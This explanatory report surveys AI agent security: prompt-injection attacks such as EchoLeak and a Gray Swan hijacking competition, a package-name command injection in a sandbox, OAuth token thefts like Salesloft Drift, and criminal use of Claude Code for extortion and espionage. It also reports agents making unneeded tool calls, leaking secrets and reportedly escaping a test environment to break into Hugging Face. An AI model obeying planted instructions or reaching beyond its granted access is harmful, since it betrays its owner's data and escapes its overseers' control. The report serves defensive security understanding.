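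Many security professionals find this discussion familiar. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems, they're revealing them* describes where that access comes from: a company copies one employee's permissions to the next, people keep their old access when they change jobs, and somebody shares a folder "temporarily" and never checks it again. Trusting a permission once it has been granted is also an old habit. The standard example in *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, is a phone app that keeps a permission for the whole session after the user taps "allow".

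The Cline case fits this view well. Any program that sorted reports while sharing credentials with the release system would have been a security risk, whether or not it contained a language model. The test for each incident is whether a simple script or a careless temporary worker with the same credential would have led to the same harm. If so, the weakness is an old one, and the old remedies (narrower permissions, expiry dates, separate accounts) should work.

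Companies could tolerate loose permissions because most employees never looked through all the folders they could open. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, tested whether agents show the same restraint, using simulated tools for banking, healthcare, email and other private matters. An agent asked to check a balance needs one tool, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. All seven models made unnecessary calls, averaging about 0.7 per request. Offering more tools led to more unnecessary calls, though with diminishing effect. Precise wording almost eliminated the problem, while vague requests led agents to use 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. Calls counted as unnecessary if the user's literal words didn't require them, though some users would have welcomed the extra information. Even so, permissions that nobody used for years look much less harmless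 once an agent has them.

Some failures also happen when permissions are set correctly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* imagines a research agent that reads a malicious web page and passes its instructions to a trusted finance agent, which then discloses information it shouldn't. Each agent may have only the access its job requires. A script would not have followed instructions from a web page, and a temporary worker might have questioned the request. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, argues that traditional controls are not enough because agents with legitimate credentials improvise.

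### Or can a capable system find its own access?

The argument that capability matters starts from a system's reachable capabilities, which include what it could do after gaining more access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do with its current access, are tiny, but its reachable capabilities are enormous. Access and capability are independent in principle, but Sharkey and colleagues expect them to rise together in very capable systems, because thieves have more reason to steal such systems and the systems may be able to copy themselves out. An owner who relies on narrow credentials is therefore assuming that the agent can't widen them.

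In more ordinary examples, nobody has to manipulate the agent. Getting from a read-only mailbox to a shop account takes several correct steps in order, and a weak model would probably fail. Lorica blames poor isolation for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the models also reportedly exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, which a weaker model might never have found.

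A direct test would be to give weak and strong models the same limited credential and measure how much access each ends up with. Capability matters most if the strong models end up with far more access, or if restrictions that worked on last year's models fail on this year's.

Existing tests mostly measure whether models take access they don't need when it is offered, and their results are mixed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that most of eleven models chose more powerful tools than necessary, especially after a weaker tool had failed, but that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro used 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.18 times for the older DeepSeek-v3, though the older model also missed more of the tools it needed. Neither result shows how much access a model could obtain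 if it tried, since a model may be able to find more access but seldom do so.

In everyday use, agents rarely have to find access, because people give it to them. Anthropic found that its users give agents less freedom than the models could handle. The longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all played a part. If so, an agent's access can keep growing for some time without a better model, because its owner keeps approving its requests.

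## How can an outsider turn an agent against the person it works for?

An outsider can misuse somebody else's agent by putting instructions in text that it reads. Anyone can send an email to a mailbox the agent checks, post a review on a shop page it visits, or file a bug report in a software project it maintains. If the agent follows the instructions, the outsider can use the owner's access without stealing any passwords or tokens.

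### Why a model can mistake text for an order

Before an agent's language model writes its next step, the surrounding software assembles one long text containing the vendor's rules, the owner's request, a list of tools, and the contents of the emails and web pages the agent has opened for the task. The software can mark where each part came from, but the model processes them all together, and any of them can influence the next tool call.

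Developers train models to rank the vendor's rules above the owner's request, and both above anything on a web page. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions on a web page. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, the training only changes probabilities, and the model applying the ranking is the same one the attacker is trying to persuade.

Older software had a similar problem with a cleaner solution. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, an attacker can enter a name that contains another command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never runs the name as code. Researchers have tried to give language models separate channels too, but the model has to learn to treat them differently, and it does so imperfectly.

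The line between instructions and data is also blurry in ordinary use. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox" wants it to follow instructions in emails, at least the reasonable ones. A coding agent is supposed to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. An agent that ignored all instructions in documents would be safe from this attack but not very useful. Agents therefore have to judge which instructions their owners would endorse, and they can get this wrong, as people do when they fall for fake invoices.

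The software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an attack on databases. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the hostile instructions, usually to get around the vendor's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides the instructions in content that an agent reads. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this "agent hijacking".

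Hostile text can take effect later. Many agents save notes for future sessions, and a sentence an attacker plants in those notes in March may look like established background in April. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents could be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct hostile instructions, and another in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

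### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security researchers had a name for the underlying weakness long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

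The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Tymshare had given the compiler that access for a different purpose, and the operating system could not tell whose request the compiler was serving when it used that access. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

An agent is in much the same position, except that it holds its owner's credentials instead of the compiler's permission. Surapani and colleagues list some differences, most of which make the agent's case harder. The compiler followed fixed rules, so Tymshare could find the mistake and correct it, whereas an agent's choice depends on wording and may change the next time. The request also reaches the agent inside an email or a document instead of through a form with a field for a file name. The authority may also pass through several programs before it is used.

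### A request to summarise invoices

Surapani and colleagues use the example of a company where a main agent takes requests from staff and hands parts of the work to specialised sub-agents.

1. An employee asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. This gives it permission to read, and nothing else.
2. The agent opens a message in which an outsider has planted instructions. Opening the message is part of the job, so nothing has gone wrong yet.
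3. The planted text asks for something extra, such as forwarding data or starting a payment. The agent treats this as part of the employee's request.
4. The main agent passes the extra task to a finance sub-agent but does not pass on the limit to reading. The sub-agent receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from a trusted source.
5. The finance sub-agent calls a tool, and the tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
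6. The service at the end checks the credential and accepts the request. It can identify the caller, but it cannot see that a stranger's email was the reason for the call.

The employee's limit disappears in two places. In step 3, the attacker's words take on the employee's authority, and in step 4, the software loses the restriction that could still have contained the mistake. If the sub-agent had received a read-only credential, the payment would have failed even though the email had fooled the main agent. By step 6, it is too late to contain the mistake. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

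Dantuluri and Sundi also looked at how easily developers could make the mistake in step 4. Of four widely used ways to build or connect agents, three (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with the authority it received. The fourth, MCP's authorization rules, had partial limits. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test on LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of those three is presented as an authorization system, so the results mainly show that each developer has to add the limits separately. Both work for VotalAI, which sells software that adds such limits.

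One simulation modeled a company with 8,100 possible combinations of tools and files. When every agent shared one broad credential, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all of them, although its task needed only one or two.

### What a hijacked agent needs

Prompt injection works on plain chatbots too, but the attacker gains less from it. Hidden text on a web page might make a chatbot recommend a fake customer support number, but the user still has to believe the answer, call the number and read out a card number. A hijacked agent with a payment tool can send the money itself, and the user may see only a summary of the invoices.

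As Surapani and colleagues argue, the damage from hostile text depends less on how clever the text is than on what the agent reading it can do.

Willison described the most dangerous combination in June 2025 and called it the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker can steal the data by writing instructions in that content for the agent to collect it and send it out. This particular theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

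People can easily give an agent access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out without noticing that they have combined all three. A mailbox that the agent can both read and send from is enough, because it contains years of private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and lets the agent send messages to outsiders. Removing permission to send email does not necessarily stop data from leaving. If the agent can open web pages, it can put stolen text into the web address it requests, and whoever runs that website will find the text in the server's log. An answer that displays an image from an outside website can leak data in the same way. People also combine tools from different companies, so one company's connector may provide the private data and another's may provide the way to send it out, even though neither company's own product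 has all three parts.

The trifecta is a rule about stealing information, and people sometimes apply it too widely. An agent without all three elements may still be quite dangerous. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files or pay an invoice needs only hostile text and a tool that can delete or pay, not private data or a way to send data out.

### Demonstrations and real victims

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The attacker's instructions in the email then made Copilot put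 confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's browser requested that address automatically, as it does when loading an image. Microsoft had filters to detect injected instructions and remove outside links, but the researchers found ways past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

In this attack, Copilot only had to read the company's files and display an answer. It did not send an email or operate a website. An assistant that its owner thinks of as a chatbot can therefore have all three parts of the trifecta.

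A few months later, the security company Radware showed that an attack could also work without the employee's browser. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*, a malicious email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive data and leak it from OpenAI's own cloud without the user seeing any sign of it. OpenAI confirmed on 3 September 2025 that it had fixed the problem.

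In September 2026, Check Point Research, part of another security company, published a more elaborate attack on ChatGPT under the title *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an environment isolated from other users' containers. The containers have no direct internet access, so they get software from a package store inside OpenAI's network. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach notes to the items in this store, and any other container could read those notes.

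In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker left instructions in a note in the package store. The victim's ChatGPT then had to receive a prompt or shared conversation that told it to check the store the next time it replied. ChatGPT followed the instructions it found there, fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT's containers off the internet, but data could still leave through the package store, which OpenAI has since taken out of service.

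The TechRadar article describes a demonstration, though its headline makes it sound like a leak of strangers' mail. Researchers also discovered EchoLeak and the Deep Research attack and reported them to the vendors. But the unauthorized Cline release and the cryptocurrency thefts that Stein cites affected real people.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Security companies have good reason to announce the flaws they find, but victims may never notice a theft, and companies embarrassed by an attack have little reason to publish the details.

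### A competition to hijack agents

Asking many people to attack the same models gives a better measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with government institutes and several AI companies, some of whose models were targets.

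The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or banking, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario started partway through a normal task and had one place where the participant could insert text, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

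An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to avoid giving the attack away, which an AI judge checked. The organisers added this condition because most users read the final reply and not the long record of tool calls behind it.

Participants hijacked every model at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and who trained a model seemed to matter more than how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

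These rates may overstate the risk from real attackers, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates are also lowered by including beginners' attempts and leaving out most attacks in which the agent did the harmful thing but then mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in roughly half of those. For a bank transfer, the 16% is arguably more relevant, because a truthful reply afterwards doesn't bring the money back.

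The same attack can work in many scenarios and against many models. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks built on nearly the same text, which told the model that it was in a simulation with special controls. With small changes, this worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers also took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

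### Newer models

Companies now publish attack rates for many of their new models, though they measure them in different ways.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
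| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in content that the agent reads | Rate per attempt | 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version | TechRepublic |

Claude Opus 4.6's results vary greatly by setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation. When attackers had 200 attempts, the model failed 78.6% of the computer tests without Anthropic's added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Its coding result was so much better that a buyer who saw only that figure might conclude Anthropic had solved the problem.

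Fable 5's score of 0.41% on the coding test is a fivefold improvement on the 2.09% that Digital Applied (2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results show that it is much easier to protect a model from attacks by its own user than from attacks in the content it reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but on 3.77% of attacks through emails, web pages and other content. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests.

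People can also disagree about whether a model has improved. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking such attacks, and criticises Anthropic for giving this little prominence under a reassuring headline. Both could be right, since a model can do better on one test and worse on another. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 falls between two earlier models.

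### Why half a percent is not small

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an agent may read thousands of messages and pages. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.005, this is about 39% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 1,000. A model ten times as resistant, with a rate of 0.05%, lowers the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 39%, but an attacker can cancel that improvement by sending ten times as many emails.

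In practice, attempts are not independent, and this sometimes helps the defender. A model with an average attack success rate of 0.5% could fail on 1% of attempts in half of all situations and never fail in the other half. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen situation would then have about a 50% chance of success, not 99.3%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough for a 99% chance of at least one success. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some tests must have been much harder to break than others.

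Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same unevenness in the competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it in the 37 scenarios that counted. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were spread evenly, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but the model was probably much safer in some situations than its average implies, and less safe in others.

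Attempts are also not independent of one another, which helps the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, and they can practise on their own account with the same product before they send anything to a target. Once they find a text that works, the average success rate no longer describes their chances. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model.

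This matters most when many people use agents built on one model. If an attacker emailed 1,000 agents that each had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying, the attacker could expect to hijack about five. An email already found to work half the time could hijack about 500. The number would probably be lower in practice, because real mailboxes differ more than repeated runs of one test and the vendor may block the text after the first complaints. But if the agents' replies show no trace of the attack, users may not complain for some time.

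## What happens when the credentials an agent holds are stolen or forgotten?

A thief who steals an agent's tokens can usually use them without fooling the agent, because most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) therefore warns that stolen tokens can give lasting access without a password or a second sign-in check.

Companies that run agents attract thieves because they often store tokens for many customers in one place. Someone who breaks into such a company may get into every customer's connected accounts, rather than just one person's mailbox. Uren (2025), in *Exploiting Authorization Sprawl Is the New Black*, expects such breaches to become normal because businesses now rent so much of their software.

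### Salesloft Drift

The largest known case involved Drift, a website chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that a conversation with a visitor could become a sales lead. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the attack. The attackers began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. Between March and June 2025, they downloaded code from the account and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connected systems.

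Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the main theft to 8–18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon access keys. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, and they used a Python program to automate the copying.

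Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published an unusually detailed account of how the attack affected it. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it for several days, and returned on 17 August to copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. In the stolen text, Cloudflare found 104 API tokens for its own services, which customers tend to paste into messages when they ask for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use. A credential meant for a website chatbot had therefore given the attacker access to data from Cloudflare's customers.

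Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The real number is probably well above 22, since many companies avoid disclosing breaches, but the 700 may include some that lost nothing. Losses also varied. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* includes a statement from Dynatrace that the exposed data was limited to business contact information.

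Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens for the Salesforce connection on 20 August, and Google says the attacks then stopped. In its notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect their accounts but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that the old tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim three days later.

The notice also told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, which was wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers had also stolen tokens for other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September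 and brought it back on 16 September. Customers who had connected other apps with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

The attackers took the chatbot's tokens from a server and used them with their own software. Nobody manipulated the chatbot itself, although CyberScoop's headline links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". A plain contact form with the same access to Salesforce would have been just as useful to the attackers, so this was ordinary token theft at a company that made an AI product. Sophos (2025), a security company that also used Drift, had never connected it directly to Salesforce and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

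### One employee's "Allow All"

The best-documented similar case of 2026 did involve an agent product, the AI Office Suite, which the AI company Context released in June 2025. Its agents could write documents and presentations and, if users connected their accounts, act in their other apps. Trend Micro traces the break-in to password-stealing malware that infected Context in about February 2026.

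Context found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March and shut the product down, but shutting down the servers did not undo any theft that had already happened. In its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company says it learned only in April, partly from one of the victims, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

The victim was Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers. Vercel was not a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and eventually read settings that customers had stored for their apps. Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive" because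 customers had not marked them as sensitive, but they could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The published accounts do not describe an agent taking part in this theft either, but the product probably made the stolen token more valuable. An agent needs broad permissions to work across all of someone's apps, so people have a reason to click "Allow All" that they would not have with a simpler tool.

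Two months later, thieves stole tokens from Klue, which Salesforce Ben describes as an AI platform for researching business competitors. The tokens connected Klue to services including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* counts at least nine victim organisations, several of them security companies. The thieves got in with a forgotten credential. Klue had created it to test a connection to another company's product, then abandoned the idea and left the credential active, according to 楊 (2026), *舊帳密成資安破口！Klue證實駭客入侵導致客戶資料外洩*.

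### Stealing the use of a model

Some thieves want API keys so they can use AI models at the owner's expense. In October 2026, attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. The breach affected 1.4% of users of its online Console, where some developers store keys for AI services. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that developers then complained of unauthorized charges. OpenCode linked the breach to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, though sceptics said nobody had shown this.

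*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been harvesting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models at somebody else's expense. Such a token may not give them access to anyone's email, and the owner's most immediate problem is the bill for the hackers' usage.

### What Moltbook exposed

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Soon after Moltbook opened in January 2026, the security company Wiz found that a badly configured database exposed about 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

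The exposure was less serious than the figure of 1.5 million suggests, because about 17,000 people owned all those agents and each token let its holder act as an agent on Moltbook, not open the owner's email or bank account. However, some of the private messages contained keys for outside services, including OpenAI's. Wiz could also change existing posts. An attacker with the same access could have planted hidden instructions for visiting agents, some of which had credentials for their owners' accounts. Unlike stealing the tokens, that attack would have required an agent to follow the instructions.

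### Secrets in the files an agent reads

A company can keep an OAuth token out of the text its model receives, but developers often leave other keys and passwords in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings a computer provides to the programs it runs. A coding agent may read these files and variables to learn how a project works. The secrets then become part of the model's input, and the agent may repeat them in an answer, a log or the code it writes.

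*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The assistant also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and reported that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. A model's own report is weaker evidence than a record of the files it opened, and one assistant's behaviour does not show how common the problem is. TechRadar tagged the article with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, so the story may have come from a company that sells a remedy.

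Unlike the theft at Salesloft, this leak depended on how an agent works. A conventional script usually looks up the one setting it needs, but an agent that is unsure where to look may read everything, even with no attacker involved.

### Cloud credentials beside the agent's code

Many agents write and run code in a sandbox on a cloud service. If the code needs a company's stored data, the company can attach a role to the sandbox, which gives programs inside it temporary credentials. Anyone who can run a command in the sandbox may be able to collect those credentials.

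*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes how a researcher at BeyondTrust did this with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a set of tools for building agents. One tool installed software packages in the sandbox. It checked each package name for five forbidden characters, but not for line breaks, so the researcher could enter "pandas", a real package, followed by a line break and a command, and the sandbox ran both. Amazon released a fix in April 2026, but the researcher got around it by hiding a command in square brackets, which are allowed in package names. Amazon released a second fix in July.

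This research tested one toolkit and did not measure how many companies were exposed. The attack yielded cloud credentials only if the customer had attached a role, and that role's permissions determined what the attacker could do with them. BeyondTrust sells software for controlling access to accounts, so the finding also helps its business.

The same mistake makes SQL injection possible, and any program that installs packages could make it. Agents give attackers another way to exploit it, because hidden instructions on a web page might persuade an agent to install a package with a malicious name. Fixing the installer doesn't remove the credentials. If an attacker can persuade the agent to write and run code they choose, that code may be able to request the credentials directly.

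### Agents that nobody switched off

People stop using agents without revoking the agents' access. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a 12-week study by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' working systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

The 44% figure is the better estimate of how many agents people have forgotten, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report could easily sit idle for 60 days. Even that figure may not hold elsewhere, since Arrakis studied only its own customers and has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, says unused agents remain because most companies have nobody responsible for removing them.

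A forgotten agent may also have more access than its original job required. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor describes an employee onboarding agent connected to payroll, personnel records and internal apps. He argues that companies approve the agent but often don't review the accounts it uses, even as its permissions accumulate. Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, gives no figures.

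Arrakis also found that 19% of the agents had non-expiring API keys or tokens in their configurations. A thief who finds one can use it without the agent, as the thieves at Klue used a credential left over from an abandoned test.

Some forgotten agents are also dangerous because an outsider can start them. Many agents run when another program sends a message to a particular web address, called a webhook. If the sender does not have to sign the message, the agent cannot check where it came from. Arrakis found that about a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started this way from outside the company. In some cases, a stranger needed only the address. The agent would then run with all its stored credentials, without the stranger having to steal them.

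## How do people use agents with accounts to harm others?

A hacked email account may hold ten years of messages, of which perhaps a dozen are useful to the thief. Until recently, a person had to read through the messages to find them. An agent can search the whole account overnight, pull out the contracts and passwords, and try the passwords on other accounts.

An attacker who directs an agent doesn't need to hijack it, and approval requests don't protect the victims because the attacker answers them. The agent may use the attacker's own accounts, accounts opened under a false name, or stolen ones.

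### One extortionist, seventeen organisations

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a single criminal used Claude Code in the summer of 2025 to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal told Claude that this was authorised security testing, and Claude Code then helped to break into networks, collect credentials and copy files. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's computers.

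The agent probably helped most by sorting through the stolen data, since a thief who can't read a balance sheet can do little with a victim's financial records. Claude read these records to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Claude also wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's financial figures, staff numbers and industry regulations. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude drew up a "profit plan" for exploiting an organisation with donors. The options were to blackmail the organisation, sell the data, or blackmail the largest donors one by one. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

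Another criminal connected Claude to logs from password-stealing malware. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited and ranked the victim's interests, which helps a thief decide whom to target first.

Some people get their access from an employer. North Korean workers who apparently could not write basic code themselves took remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and relied on Claude to do the work. The companies issued their credentials, and Claude mostly wrote code and explained messages from colleagues, much of which a text-only model could have done.

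### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

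People chose the targets. Groups of Claude agents mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found, and a person decided whether to break in. Once inside, the agents collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. People had to approve using those credentials to go further into the network, and they decided which data to take. In one example, an agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

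Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't explain what unit it used, and the share depends heavily on the unit. In the database example, the person accounted for about 5% of the time but close to 100% of the decisions about whether to go further. Ordinary hacking tools also automate thousands of small steps without any AI, and this group mostly used such tools. Claude replaced the person who reads the results and picks the next tool.

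Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers were unconvinced by the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other companies use to check their own systems. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else. Anthropic's announcement also first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second, which the company later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. These objections cast more doubt on the claim of autonomy than on whether the break-ins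 happened.

### What changed in 2026

By the following summer, the method had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Spies, criminals and a lone activist had all used agents to target many victims at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. This time, Anthropic listed technical traces for several cases.

Some of the fastest cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One intruder used a single developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over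 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

Thieves could already copy data quickly without agents, but agents shorten the time spent studying an account first. The thieves who used Drift's tokens against Cloudflare copied its data within minutes, after studying the account for days. Anthropic notes that the people behind the newer thefts often did not understand the systems they had entered and relied on the agent to understand them.

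Agents also keep working when their owners are away. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. Scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access tokens and collected victims' cloud files with nobody present, so the tokens' short lifespan gave the victims little protection. A plain script can also renew tokens, but the agents handled the harder task of rewriting the group's malware until security software stopped detecting it.

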